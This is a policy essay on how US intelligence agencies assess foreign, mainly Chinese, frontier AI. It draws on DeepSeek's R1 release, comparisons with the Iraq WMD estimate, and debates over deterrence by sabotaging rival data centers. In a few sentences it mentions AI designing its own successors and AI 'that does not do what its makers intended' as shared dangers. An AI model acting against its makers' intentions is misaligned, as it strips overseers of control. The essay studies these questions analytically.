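Biden also divided the testing of AI models among agencies. The AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department office, would deal with American developers and run unclassified tests. The NSA would run classified tests of whether models could help with cyber attacks, and the Energy Department would do the same for nuclear weapons. Energy was to find a quick and secure way to bring models, including open-weight ones, into its facilities, and to finish its first tests within 30 days of receiving a model. He was mainly worried about misuse of American models, but the same tests would work on a Chinese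 model with published weights.

The White House (2025) addressed the issue more directly that July, when its AI Action Plan recommended that the government "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" with security implications. Five bodies were to collaborate: the Intelligence Community, the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The plan names a leader for many other tasks, but it gives this one no leader, deadline or budget. The Robb-Silberman Commission had proposed mission managers to fill this kind of gap. In January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) was still asking how the White House science office was coordinating the agencies' work on the plan.

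President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on June 5, 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which told the DNI to prioritize collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI. That information includes chips, data centers, models, their uses and foreign governments' AI policies. The State Department is to work out how to share the findings with allies.

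This is the clearest assignment so far, and priorities matter when collectors are as busy as the NSA's were before the Iraq war. But the instruction sets no deadline, while most of the paragraphs around it give officials 90 or 120 days to act. It also names no office to do the work and requires no report. Biden's memorandum required ODNI to report to the president annually for at least five years on what the intelligence agencies had done under it. The Trump document that replaced it has no equivalent requirement for the work on foreign AI.

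Congress has mostly legislated on the intelligence agencies' own use of AI. The intelligence authorization act that Trump signed in December 2025 required the agencies to keep DeepSeek's software off their systems and the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage. An older provision, in the act for fiscal year 2021, has been more useful to outsiders. It requires a yearly report on worldwide threats, and the agencies publish an unclassified version.

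### The offices that do the work

CAISI is the only one of these bodies whose judgments of Chinese models outsiders can check in detail. It was the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it the job of assessing adversaries' AI systems, the spread of foreign AI and the state of international competition. It has no spies or satellites, but according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it has a significant concentration of technical expertise and voluntary agreements under which major developers let it test their models before release. Testing unreleased American models also helps it assess Chinese ones, because testers know better what the Chinese models have to match. Developers can withdraw from these agreements, however.

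On June 2, 2026, Trump also ordered several agencies to create, within 60 days, a classified process for deciding which models are advanced enough to need special oversight, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The NSA then makes the formal decision. The order's public text contains little about foreign models, but the NSA would face no technical barrier to running the same tests on any model whose weights it can obtain.

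The CIA created a mission center for technology in October 2021 to bring together collectors and analysts who work on the subject. The center also covered economic security, climate change and global health. The CIA set up a separate center for China at the same time, so a Chinese AI company falls within the scope of both. The agency does not publish the centers' size or their analysis.

The Energy Department owns the laboratories that tested Iraq's aluminum tubes. One of them, Oak Ridge, runs a supercomputer with about 38,000 processors of the kind used for AI, so its engineers know how hard it is to keep that many chips working together. The department's weapons scientists can also judge whether a model's answers would help someone build a bomb. But private companies train the frontier models and employ most of the people who know the newest training methods.

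### What the agencies tell the public

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, published in March 2026, has a section on AI about 350 words long. Two of its sentences are about a particular foreign country, China. In one, the assessment calls China the most capable competitor and states that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. In the other, it attributes China's spread of AI at home and abroad to the country's talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships.

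The section does not estimate how far behind China is. It names no Chinese company or model, cites no evidence and gives no level of confidence for its claims. The agencies were more specific on other subjects in the same document. They expected the number of missiles that could reach the United States to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and wrote that al-Qaeda "probably" had between 15,000 and 28,000 members. A year earlier, they had also given a level of confidence about Chinese AI, writing that China "almost certainly" had a strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030.

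The claim about 2030 is also hard to test because the agencies did not define leadership in AI. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution scholar, told a House committee in April that he thought Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI throughout the economy and were not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. The agencies' reasons for China's strength fit his view fairly well, since they concern adoption. But a country could lead in adoption while its best model was eight months behind, so a policymaker would want to know which kind of leadership the agencies meant.

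Journalists noticed the larger role of AI more than the lack of detail. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found AI far more prominent than in 2024 or 2025, though the agencies had dropped their earlier warnings about AI and disinformation. The National Interest (2026) approved of the assessment's attention to AI but criticized it for hedging on the most pressing threats, such as the most likely crisis over Taiwan. The AI section has the opposite problem, because readers can't tell from a judgment without hedges how strong the evidence is.

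ODNI offered policymakers more information in a classified setting. Outsiders cannot know how many analysts work on Chinese AI, which Chinese companies the agencies have penetrated, or whether there is a National Intelligence Estimate on the subject. Biden's annex, the annex that Trump ordered for early September 2026, and part of the House Homeland Security Committee's November 2026 report on Chinese models are all secret. The public assessment gives no indication of how good or extensive the secret analysis is.

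### Hiring, clearances and help from companies

The public evidence on staffing is mostly discouraging, though it concerns AI specialists in general, and outsiders cannot count the analysts who work on foreign AI. Biden's memorandum acknowledged a "shortfall of AI-relevant talent within Government". In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed many federal employees still on probation, including recent AI hires. That May the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA would shed about 1,200 positions over several years. Gabbard's cuts at ODNI followed in August.

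The administration has also tried to recruit technologists. In December 2025 it launched the US Tech Force to bring about 1,000 of them into the government for two years at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. By June 2026 it had brought on 10, according to Washington Technology. Ordinary federal salaries stop a little below $200,000, and the leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. This gap is far wider than the one that worried the National Research Council in 2001.

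Security clearances are a separate obstacle. In early 2025 the government took about eight months on average to complete a top secret clearance, roughly the same as the gap CAISI estimated between DeepSeek V4 and the American frontier. A specialist who applied on the day of an important release might therefore start work when the model was already out of date. Applicants also generally have to be US citizens, which would exclude many of the immigrant scientists and engineers whom Biden's memorandum credited with much of the American AI industry's success.

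Trump's memorandum told agencies to use special pay and hiring rules, and ordered officials to begin setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government by early October 2026. Two earlier commissions had proposed something similar for science in general. A reserve suits AI better than most subjects because experts who stay in their jobs keep up with the field, but they would also still work for companies with a stake in the assessments.

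The government already depends heavily on those companies. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* that the FBI and ODNI were to build "deep, proactive" relationships with them. The memorandum also requires agencies to cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but it allows exceptions for sharing threat intelligence and for testing, evidently so that a contract dispute would not cut off that information.

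One result of the relationship appeared in September 2026, when the NSA, the FBI and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The agencies dated the campaign to late 2024 and listed the American models that each company had targeted (Stan 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). They called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

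American developers can see who sends requests to their models, and the agencies usually can't, so much of the evidence probably came from the developers. They know this subject best, but they are not neutral. A company that wants tighter limits on Chinese rivals gains from showing that those rivals copy, and one that wants lighter regulation at home gains from showing that the rivals are close behind. The same company may prefer to tell investors that its lead is large. An analyst can allow for these motives by asking for the underlying records, as the CIA should have done with Curveball's interviews, but has to know enough about AI to interpret them.

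### DeepSeek's R1 as a test of warning

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and published its weights. In the company's own tests, it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had been fully released six weeks earlier. On January 27 the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Trump called the release a wake-up call. The next day his press secretary said that the National Security Council was looking into what the release meant for security.

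R1 surprised many people who had thought Chinese companies were years behind and that US limits on chip sales would keep them there. They were also startled by the cost, which DeepSeek put at about $5.6 million for the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on. Most of this information was public before R1 came out.

| Date | What DeepSeek published | What a reader could have learned |
|---|---|---|
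| February 2024 | A paper on a mathematics model | The reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek later used for R1 |
| May 2024 | V2 and a paper on its design | Answers cheap enough to start a price war among Chinese companies |
| November 20, 2024 | A preview of R1, usable only on DeepSeek's website | Scores on some mathematics tests that DeepSeek said matched o1-preview, which was ten weeks old, and a promise to publish the model |
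| December 26, 2024 | V3, with its weights and a detailed paper | The $5.6 million figure, the number of chips and the training methods |

Biden's October 2024 memorandum is the best public record of the official view beforehand. He wrote that the United States had "benefited from a head start" and that competitors were working hard to catch up. That was true, but he did not estimate the size of the lead, so nobody could later check his view against what happened.

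Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who had chaired a national commission on AI and security, put the American lead over China at two or three years in May 2024. On December 15 he told ABC News that China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months, naming DeepSeek as an example. People who followed Chinese AI closely had noticed earlier. In November the newsletter ChinaTalk published a translated interview in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was getting advanced chips, not money.

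Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued most strongly that nobody should have been surprised. Shortly after R1 appeared, he wrote that V3 was the real innovation and should have made people take notice a month earlier. He said the cost of training a model to a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training one of those models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that was $30 million, the trend implies a cost of $9 million to $13 million by the time DeepSeek trained V3. DeepSeek reported spending about half as much on a somewhat weaker model, which is impressive but consistent with the trend. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and supports limits on chip sales, so he had reason to play down its achievement, but readers can check the arithmetic.

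The papers look more conclusive in hindsight than they were. Several Chinese companies were announcing excellent test scores in 2024, and CAISI later found that such scores tend to overstate the models' abilities. A cautious analyst could reasonably have discounted the November preview, which nobody outside DeepSeek could examine properly. There was much less reason to discount V3, because from December 26 anyone with enough rented chips could run it, and a specialist could check the reported computing time against the published design in an afternoon.

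Missing information therefore explains little of the public surprise, though it may explain more of the surprise about how DeepSeek built its models. Outsiders did not know how many chips the company had in total, and still have only estimates. According to Bloomberg, Microsoft's security researchers noticed in the autumn of 2024 that people possibly linked to DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. This came out only after R1's release. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the intelligence agencies.

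Inattention explains more of the surprise over DeepSeek. The cost figure that alarmed investors in late January had been public for a month, but that month included the holidays and a change of president. Expertise mattered too, because someone had to recognize which of many Chinese papers deserved attention, and those who did were mostly company researchers and independent writers. By late December, an analyst who had read DeepSeek's papers could have warned that a Chinese company would probably publish a reasoning model close to OpenAI's o1 within a few months.

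Somebody in the government may have written exactly that. No agency has released what it told the president about DeepSeek before January 20, so outsiders know that politicians and investors were surprised but can't tell whether analysts were. The government's public testing was slow, however. CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models came eight months after R1, though by 2026 it was working much faster.

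## Whether weak technical intelligence matters more for AI than for weapons

So far, weak technical intelligence has done much more harm with weapons than with AI. The mistaken Estimate of October 2002 helped make the case for a war, while the surprise over DeepSeek's R1 cost investors money. The argument that AI will reverse this rests on four differences: the leading experts work for private companies, the technology changes faster than agencies can write estimates, software leaves little physical trace, and a mistake might do more harm. All four claims are at least partly true, but each has a counterargument that weakens it.

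### Experts outside the government

The CIA could ask Oak Ridge, a government laboratory whose enrichment specialists already had security clearances, whether an aluminum tube would work in a centrifuge. The people who know most about training frontier models, however, work for a few companies and can't describe their best methods without giving away trade secrets. Their knowledge also ages quickly, so a researcher who leaves an AI company for a two-year government post may be well behind former colleagues before the post ends. An enrichment engineer who retired in 1990 could still have judged Iraq's tubes in 2002, because the centrifuge designs in dispute dated from the 1940s and 1950s.

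The government already consults the companies, but they have an interest in the answer. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, writes in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the US government has little influence on beliefs about advanced AI compared with companies and individuals who gain investment by talking it up. Asking several companies does not help if they all lean the same way. If five American developers each describe Chinese companies as two months closer than they are, their average is also two months wrong.

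But employing experts in government did not guarantee a disinterested answer either. The Energy Department rejected the evidence of the aluminum tubes and still endorsed the CIA's conclusion about Iraq's nuclear program. AI companies' opinions are also easier to check. A developer who thinks a Chinese rival is two months behind is in effect predicting how strong the rival's next model will be, and officials can track which developers predict well.

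The lack of government experts therefore does the most harm on questions that no model release will settle, such as how to judge a rival's unpublished methods or whether an odd research paper is important. It matters less for measuring published models, which CAISI already does well.

### Estimates that go out of date

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person, was doubling about every 3.6 months. A National Intelligence Estimate normally takes several months to write. If one took four months and the METR trend held, the best models could handle tasks more than twice as long by the time it was finished. After a year the tasks would be about ten times as long. The 2002 Estimate put an Iraqi bomb five to seven years away, so a delay of a few months would have made little difference to its value.

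A statement that Chinese models can do ten-hour tasks is out of date within weeks, while an estimate that they are eight months behind American models stays roughly true for as long as both countries improve at the same pace. Agencies could therefore keep their assessments accurate for longer by estimating the gap and updating the level of capability separately. But the same gap matters more when progress is fast. At METR's rate, a country eight months behind has models that can handle tasks only about a fifth as long as the leader's can. If task length took a year to double, they could handle tasks more than 60 percent as long.

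Fast progress also exposes mistakes. CAISI had important new Chinese models to test in April, June and July 2026, so an analyst who had misjudged one of these companies could find out within weeks. By contrast, Curveball's reports on Iraqi weapons began in early 2000, and the CIA did not declare them fabricated until May 2004. Frequent releases would also let agencies measure their own accuracy. An office that made ten checkable predictions about each of 12 releases a year would have 300 results in two and a half years. Predictions about the same model would tend to be right or wrong together, so the effective sample would be smaller, but still far better for judging accuracy than anything available on hidden weapons.

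This helps only if the correction arrives before someone acts on the mistake and leaders pay attention to it. In February 2003 inspectors in Iraq found that the wall in Curveball's story was permanent, and soon afterward the IAEA exposed the Niger uranium documents as forgeries. Both corrections came before the invasion but did not stop it.

Some people also expect progress to become so fast that there will be no time to correct anything. They think AI systems could quickly reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, by designing their own successors. Jason Ross Arnold warned in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before a rival's intelligence agencies had a clear picture of it. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025)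 that most projections allow months to years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also thinks a rival would probably have time to notice, but adds that missing the early signs will matter less if progress is slow enough that no country gains a decisive lead. Progress is dangerous when it is fast enough to produce such a lead and too fast for outsiders to follow. This has never happened, so estimates of how long it would take are forecasts, and a government should not plan on having years.

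### What a software project leaves to find

A nuclear program tends to become detectable eventually. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union could not have an atomic bomb before mid-1950 and would more probably have one in 1953. The Soviets tested one that August, and according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, weather aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive traces in the days and weeks after the explosion. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe the Soviets had the bomb until they saw further evidence. The paper argues that superintelligence will probably have no equivalent of the filters, and that people may recognize it only gradually.

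Software is also easy to copy. Libya's centrifuge equipment had to travel by ship, which gave the United States a chance to seize it. A government that steals the weights of a frontier model has a working model as soon as it finds enough chips to run it. Analysts overestimated Libya because they took its purchases as evidence of skill. They could underestimate a country that steals a model, since it might suddenly have a very capable system despite having few good AI researchers.

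Training a new frontier model is much harder to hide. Scher and colleagues base their proposed treaty on the fact that such training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the data centers are too large and give off too much heat to be easily put underground. But a project a little behind the frontier could use a few megawatts and escape notice, as the earlier calculation showed.

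Chinese companies also have less reason to hide their work than Iraq did. Iraq had to conceal even its order for rocket tubes, because the import was illegal. A Chinese company has reason to hide smuggled chips, but it gains customers and investors by advertising a good model. Scher and Thiergart expect large training runs to stay in a few big data centers as long as nobody restricts them. They think a government cheating on a treaty might spread a run over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Threats to attack data centers would probably have the same effect. If so, the evidence that analysts now rely on could disappear once governments began using it to choose targets.

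Published models are the biggest advantage AI analysts have over their predecessors. Laboratories could spin Iraq's aluminum tubes until they broke, but no test could show what Iraq wanted them for. Much of what analysts need to know about a published AI model is what it can do, and testers can measure that directly. They still can't learn whether the company has a better private model or what the Chinese military plans to do with either.

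### The size of the stakes

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that AI could upset the balance of power between nations. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if only one country had superintelligence, it might invent weapons fast enough to undermine nuclear deterrence and dominate all the others. If that is right, overlooking a rival's project could be worse than any past intelligence failure.

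James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues in a chapter of Kreps and colleagues that no government could be confident of destroying a well-protected nuclear force in a single strike, however good its AI, because it could never rehearse the attack. The defender can move submarines and launchers at random, build decoys, and keep control systems off any network. A perfect missile defense would be harder still. A country with a large lead in AI therefore could not safely invade or coerce a nuclear power. Fearon worries more about AI helping small groups make biological weapons.

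Fearon's argument is persuasive about wars between nuclear powers, where the defender's countermeasures are cheap and already understood. It is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. It also does not settle what leaders will believe, and a leader who wrongly thinks a rival is about to escape nuclear deterrence may act on that belief.

The harm from the Iraq error, in contrast, is documented. The war lasted more than eight years and killed well over 100,000 people. Better intelligence might not have prevented it, but the war did happen, whereas people have only imagined an AI disaster, in several incompatible ways. OpenAI similarly wrote in a paper on international security that the future characteristics of AI are unclear enough to allow "radically different, and often incompatible, visions".

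Higher stakes do not automatically make intelligence more valuable. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a rival has a secret project, which would do 100 units of harm if nobody stopped it. The government can stop the project, but its action would also do harm, through spending, retaliation and lost trust, whether or not the project exists. The table shows how much the government would gain by knowing whether it exists.

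| Cost of acting | Probability above which it pays to act | Best choice at 40% | Expected loss | Expected loss if the government knew the truth | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Act | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 30% | Act | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| 90 | 90% | Wait | 40 | 36 | 4 |

Intelligence is most useful when the drawbacks of acting are neither very small nor almost as bad as the danger itself. A government will resort to sabotage on slight suspicion if doing so has few drawbacks, but it won't start a ruinous war unless it is nearly certain of the danger, so better intelligence is less likely to change its decision in either case.

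Now suppose the feared harm is 10,000 units instead of 100, and acting still costs 30. The government acts in either case, and knowing the truth still saves it only 18, the expected cost of attacking something that does not exist. But to change its decision, evidence would now have to bring the probability that the project exists below 0.3 percent, rather than 30 percent. No intelligence agency can be that sure a secret project is absent. Good intelligence is therefore worth more for AI if both the feared harm and the cost of acting are greater, but leaders will have less use for it if only their fear has grown.

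### Nuclear, biological and AI programs

In 2005 the commission thought that US agencies were less prepared for biological weapons than for nuclear ones. Whether AI is more like biological or nuclear weapons therefore gives some indication of how much the same weaknesses would impair US intelligence on foreign AI.

| | Nuclear | Biological | Frontier AI | Closer match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical footprint | Large plants, rare materials, and a test explosion that sensors can detect abroad | Research fits in a small laboratory, while large-scale production is easier to notice | Very large data centers at the frontier, a few megawatts some way behind it | Nuclear at the frontier, biological behind it |
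| Dual use | A fairly separate industry | Much the same equipment and knowledge as medicine | The same model can repair software or attack it | Biological |
| Location of expertise | Government laboratories | Universities, companies and health agencies | A few companies | Biological, but more concentrated |
| Speed | Years | Months to years | Months | Neither |
| Testability | Analysts can test parts they obtain | Analysts seldom obtain anything to test | Anyone can test a published model, and no outsider can test a private one | Neither |

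Like biology, AI has both civilian and military uses, which makes inspections harder for governments to accept. The arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in a chapter of the same collection why governments have accepted nuclear inspectors but will probably refuse AI ones. An inspector in a nuclear power plant learns very little about the country's army or its other industries. An inspector checking what a data center was doing might need to see its algorithms, its data and how its owners use them, which could reveal military weaknesses and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control, and Fearon cites work by Volpe that puts biotechnology there too.

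United Nations inspectors came closer to the truth about Iraq's weapons than US agencies did. If nobody can inspect AI companies, intelligence agencies will have no comparable check on their beliefs about hidden projects, and weaknesses in their intelligence will matter more. Vaynman and Volpe expect most AI breakthroughs to remain fairly visible because companies make them for profit, but they warn that a government could use this open commercial work as cover for military projects.

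The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. A secret AI project could similarly be hidden among the servers of an ordinary cloud company.

Weak technical intelligence matters more for AI because AI develops quickly, but less because analysts can test many of the models. After the Gulf War, American agencies had more than a decade to work out what Iraq was doing, but almost nothing to test. With AI, they have months and a regular supply of working models. AI therefore most resembles weapons when a project's owners publish nothing. Analysts then face concealment like that of a biological weapons program, with less time to learn from their mistakes.

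### Mistakes that lead to sabotage or war

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a form of deterrence that would depend directly on judging rivals' AI projects. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country made an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage the attempt. MAIM would require a government to know what a rival is using its computers to build, whereas mutual assured destruction required it to know whether someone had attacked it.

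Arnold gives an example of each mistake. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was close to superintelligence, and sabotage what was just a national cloud computing service. Or they might fail to hear about a new model design and do nothing while China pulled ahead. He also expects governments under threat of sabotage to spread false information that makes their programs look weaker. Iraq may have had the opposite motive, since admitting that it had no weapons could have made it look weak.

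Even a low rate of false alarms becomes a serious problem over many years. Suppose two governments watch each other, and each has a 5 percent chance every year of mistaking an ordinary project for a bid for superintelligence. The chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is about 64 percent, or about 18 percent if each government's annual chance is 1 percent. Nobody knows the real rates, but the experience of Iraq does not suggest they would be below 1 percent.

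Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they blame the race for superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that frightened governments would consider sabotage anyway, and that it is safer if those governments have already agreed on warnings, verification and taking small steps before large ones. They also think rivals don't need to agree on an exact limit, since vague threats have helped protect the American power grid from destructive cyberattacks.

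They are right that the fear would exist without their proposal, and small first steps would make a false alarm less harmful. But a government that has announced a policy of sabotage has to act on estimates it might otherwise have set aside, or its threat will lose credibility. The power grid is also an easier case, because everyone can tell when the power fails. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the proposal's red lines as both unclear and impossible to monitor. Delaney points out that a country could enlarge its training runs gradually, so that its rivals never have an obvious moment to object.

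Delaney is unusually open about the uncertainty. He estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would act and delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent. These are one person's guesses, but Delaney carries the uncertainty of each step into the next, which the 2002 Estimate failed to do with the tubes.

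In a RAND study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) analyzed three ways the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) might lead to a preventive war, one that a country starts now because it expects to be weaker later. They judged the probability low in absolute terms, but thought a country more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion.

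If that is correct, it would be especially dangerous for the leading country to overestimate how quickly its rival is catching up. The United States is now ahead, so American agencies' estimates of China could matter more in this respect than Chinese estimates of the United States.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, lists four things that RAND thinks a leader would weigh in deciding whether to attack a rival: how large and lasting the shift in power would be, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict is coming anyway. Only some of these are matters of technical intelligence. An agency that measured Chinese models perfectly could still be wrong about whether China meant to use them for coercion. Analysts of Iraq's politics neglected this sort of question.

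### Mistakes about the size of a lead

Most intelligence errors will probably affect budgets and schedules long before anyone considers an attack. In the late 1950s, American forecasts predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had a few dozen at most, but the supposed "missile gap" had already helped to justify a large American build-up. An exaggerated view of Chinese AI could also help to justify a build-up, and safety might suffer as a result. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in Kreps and colleagues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as the technology improves.

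The size of a country's lead also determines how long it can slow down without being overtaken. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Suppose the government believes the American lead is eight months and persuades companies to pause for five months to work on safety. If the lead is really four months, a Chinese company will be a month ahead when the Americans resume. If the government believes the lead is three months and it is really eight, it will reject a five-month pause that would have left American companies ahead. Published estimates of the lead differ by enough to change this decision.

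Underestimating a rival can also leave a government unprepared. If officials learned that an American model could find flaws in widely used software, they might rely on the overall gap between American and Chinese models and assume they had eight months to repair the flaws before a Chinese open-weight model could find them too. But CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 lagged by only four months in cyber attacks. With a lag that short, officials would still have half their repairs to do when anyone could download a model able to exploit the remaining flaws.

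China could make the same mistake about the United States. Delaney notes that a larger share of influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China may discover an American lead late and suddenly. That could be more dangerous than watching the lead grow, because a surprised government has had less time to consider its options and may think it has only a few weeks to act.

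### Whether uncertainty restrains leaders

Scholars disagree about whether governments that cannot see what their rivals are doing become cautious or assume the worst. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection, argues that uncertainty is the main danger. She relies on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who described how a government that can't tell whether a neighbor's new capability is defensive will assume it isn't and arm itself, which frightens the neighbor. Kreps sees this pattern from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that reaching AGI quickly and openly would be safer than a long period in which nobody knows who has which capabilities.

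Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, because she assumes that governments and competing companies can see test results, the scale of training or similar signals. Chinese companies meet much of this condition by publishing models, but few companies anywhere disclose their training compute. She also wrote when she expected AGI in 15 to 30 years, and rapid progress since then makes a long period of uncertainty less likely. Brundage would reply that a faster race has its own dangers, and Kreps's argument does not show that haste would make governments more open with each other.

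Others expect uncertainty to restrain governments. Vaynman and Volpe argue that a country with a short lead, which it can't measure and may soon lose, has little reason to try anything dramatic. Fearon thinks that cyber espionage could make war slightly less likely, because a commander who suspects that an enemy has penetrated the army's systems will hesitate to start a complicated operation. Mueller observes that leaders are usually unwilling to take large risks knowingly, and that wars between states have been rare for 80 years despite plenty of hostility. But he adds that the major wars that do occur are often started by clever leaders who had fairly good information and made bad decisions.

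RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an abstract that Argentina's defense university republished, says uncertainty about AGI could either make the pressure for preventive action especially strong or discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing they don't know.

A government with poor information went to war in Iraq, but this may be weaker evidence than it seems for those who expect the worst from weak intelligence. The Estimate sounded confident and buried its doubts, and leaders cannot be restrained by doubts they have not heard. Those who expect caution are assuming that intelligence agencies will report their doubts clearly, which the commission found they had not done. ODNI's 2026 public assessment of Chinese AI stated no level of confidence, which suggests that agencies still do not always do so.

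The consequences of acting probably explain more of the disagreement. In the table above, a government that is 40 percent sure acts if the consequences for it would be minor and waits if they would be ruinous. A missile strike on a nuclear-armed rival would be ruinous, so uncertainty should encourage restraint. Secretly corrupting a training run or cutting a power cable does the attacker little harm if nobody finds out, so the same government might do it on weak evidence. Mueller similarly says that great-power wars are the easiest to deter, while limited and deniable attacks are harder to prevent and can grow into wars.

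The victim would then have to judge whether a failed transformer or a ruined training run was an accident, a programming error or an attack. This is technically difficult, and a government already afraid of its rival may assume it was attacked. Mueller considers the ability to trace attacks clearly desirable, because it should discourage saboteurs and prevent retaliation for ordinary breakdowns. Tracing attacks is also a job for technical intelligence, and agencies could get better at it before any crisis by investigating routine data center failures.

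### Relying less on estimates

Governments can also choose policies that work even when the estimates are wrong. In 2026 RAND proposed a strategy called AGI Rideout, in which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defenses against the military uses of rivals' AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. According to Clark, RAND's earlier study of preventive attack had similarly recommended dispersed and well-protected data centers because they would make an attack less worthwhile. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

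However, protection can make a country harder to understand. Dispersed data centers give a rival less to photograph, and Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy fortification combined with a refusal to negotiate as confirmation of hostile intentions. One option Delaney lists for people who want MAIM to work is to keep security below the highest level so that rivals can see what is happening. This would reassure a careful rival, but it would also make models easier for anyone to steal.

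*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND analysis, uses game theory to look for conditions in which rivals might cooperate. It works out the most likely moves and payoffs in several versions of the contest, then adds dangers that grow over time and threaten everyone, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intended. Those dangers could give rivals a reason to cooperate in limiting the spread of the technology. A formal model can show only what follows from its assumptions, but this one shows why it would be useful for intelligence agencies to study whether Chinese leaders believe in those shared dangers, which tests of Chinese models cannot reveal.

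Resilience and better defenses would at least limit the harm from misjudging China's strength. If American agencies had overestimated China, the United States would have spent too much on backup power and software repairs, but if they had underestimated it, the same spending would have provided some protection. Sabotaging a data center that turned out to be harmless would be a harder mistake to correct.
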